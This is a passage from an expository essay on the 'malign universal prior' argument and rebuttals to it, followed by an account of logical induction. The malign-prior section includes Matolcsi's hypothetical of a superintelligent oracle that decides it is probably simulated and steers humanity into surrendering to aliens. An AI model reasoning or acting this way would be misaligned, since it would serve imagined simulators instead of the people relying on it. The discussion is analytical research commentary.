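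The honest program consists of the laws of our universe and directions to one observer's data. The beings also have to single out our universe and that observer, so their program starts with a handicap of 128 bits (16 bytes). They recover some of it by ignoring observers who don't matter to them. Xu guesses that one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of M that suits the beings, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases multiplies their weight by 10^9 to 10^12, which recovers only 30 to 40 of the 128 bits.

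The beings may save many more bits when specifying a location. The observable universe contains roughly 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so naming one of them takes about 268 bits. Even if 10^30 of those cubic metres contained somebody making an important decision, naming one from that smaller set would take only 100 bits, which saves the beings 168 bits, more than their handicap. However, the honest program could save the same amount if it contained a short definition of a decision maker and searched for places that fit it. The argument then depends on whether a universe that evolves intelligence has a shorter description than intelligence itself, and nobody knows how to measure the length of either description.

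This point about location changed Cole Wyeth's mind, as he explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He had thought that if M gives a high probability to our being in a simulation, we should do the same. He now accepts that M leaves out our knowledge that whatever makes predictions about a universe runs on a computer or a brain inside it. M gives no more weight to data from a robot's camera than to data from the middle of a star. The hypothesis about meddling beings gets credit for explaining why the data come from a decision maker, although we don't need that explained. In this respect, the malign-prior argument is another consequence of placing the predictor outside the world.

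Wyeth also quotes a version by Wei Dai in which the other universe has the same laws as ours and its inhabitants run a trillion simulations of our world. If each simulation were as easy to locate as the original, together they would outweigh it by a trillion to one. But Wyeth lists many conditions the beings would have to meet. Their universe must be simple, and life must evolve in it fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take a long description. They must have enormous computing power and care a great deal about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rivals in other universes attempting the same thing. Moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, so M should eventually assign little probability to interference, though this could take many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior is not malign in practice.

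The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different doubt in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The beings live in a computable universe, so they can't compute M, yet they have to understand it well enough to control what it predicts. The argument therefore works only if manipulating the prior takes less computing power than using it. One reply to the post is that such differences are common, since algorithms for the same problem often vary greatly in efficiency. That is true in general, but it doesn't show that there is such a difference in this case.

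We could also exclude the beings by stopping every program after a fixed number of steps. This would usually exclude every program that simulates our own universe too, as a commenter on Wyeth's post objects. The remaining programs would be shortcuts that happen to predict well, and we would know less about how they behave in new situations.

### Probabilities and stakes

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the problem can arise without the universal prior. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity asks it whether the president will be happier in ten years after a war with aliens or after giving in to their demands. The oracle reasons that a real civilization faces such a moment once, while other civilizations could simulate it millions of times using few resources. It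 concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to ours. It therefore predicts that the simulators will show it a happy president if humanity gives in, and humanity gives in.

Matolcsi argues that people give the simulators control over the answer by asking only which observation is most probable. Suppose there are a million simulations for every real case, but the real decision affects a billion times as much as a simulated one. The decision has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being real, but the real case accounts for about 99.9 percent of what is at stake. People who care about the consequences should therefore decide as if the situation were real.

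Christiano's version relies on short descriptions, where Matolcsi's relies on large numbers of simulations. Matolcsi's version avoids the dispute over bytes, but it needs the oracle to be confident about how many simulations exist and what their makers want, which is at least as hard to estimate. Matolcsi doubts that any of this will matter in the real world in the near future, because there are more ordinary reasons why a truthful oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on.

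### Odds on digits that nobody has computed

All of these theories give the ideal agent unlimited time to calculate. For someone who knows a program for π but has no time to run it, a probability of one in ten that the 10^100th decimal digit is a 7 seems sensible. But standard probability theory requires us to give a probability of 1 to every logical consequence of what we already accept, and the digit follows from the definition of π. M doesn't help either, because its definition assumes that every program has already run. Researchers call this uncertainty about the result of a known calculation *logical uncertainty*.

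Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an answer in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for a share in every mathematical claim, and the share pays one dollar if the claim is true. A slow program works through all proofs, gradually settling claims. A *trader* is a fast program that decides each day what to buy and sell at the current prices. Its possible gains and losses are calculated under every assignment of true and false to the claims that the proofs so far leave open. The trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible gains grow without bound. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no fast trader exploits its prices.

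This is Ville's gambler again, but with limited computing time and betting on mathematical claims instead of coin tosses. Suppose that on day n the market offers shares that pay $1 if the 10^n-th digit of π is a 7, and the price stays near 20 cents. A trader can sell a share, wait for the proof, and then sell another. If one digit in ten is a 7, the trader receives 20 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average, so it makes unlimited money at limited risk. The price must therefore fall towards 10 cents. If a fast program could predict these digits better than this average does, it could trade on its predictions, and the prices would have to reflect them. Similarly, if all the outputs of some slow program are even, the price of a share in "output n is even" tends to $1, often long before anyone could compute the output.

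Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. On day n, their algorithm combines the first n traders on a list into one, limiting how much each may lose. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can't make a noticeable profit. For a single claim, such a price exists because the trader's orders have to change smoothly with the price. If the trader would still buy at a price of 1, or still sell at a price of 0, it can't gain from trading at that price. Otherwise it buys at 0 and sells at 1, so at some price in between it does neither. For many claims at once, a fixed-point theorem guarantees suitable prices. The algorithm keeps the possible profit on day n below 2^-n dollars, so the total never reaches one dollar.

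A logical inductor can be computable despite Putnam's argument because it gives sensible odds to claims it can't predict. Putnam's construction corresponds to a claim that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents, so no price can be a confident and correct prediction of it. Traders could profit by buying if the price were well below 50 cents, or by selling if it were well above, so the price of such claims settles near 50 cents. Similarly, a reflective oracle tosses a coin to answer the program that contradicts it.

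Logical inductors also keep part of Solomonoff's guarantee. For a sequence of bits about which the axioms imply nothing, the limiting prices give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that M gives it. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and most of its guarantees put no bound on how long convergence takes. The theorem about π requires the prices to approach 10 cents eventually, but in the meantime a logical inductor can price the claim about any particular digit at 90 cents.
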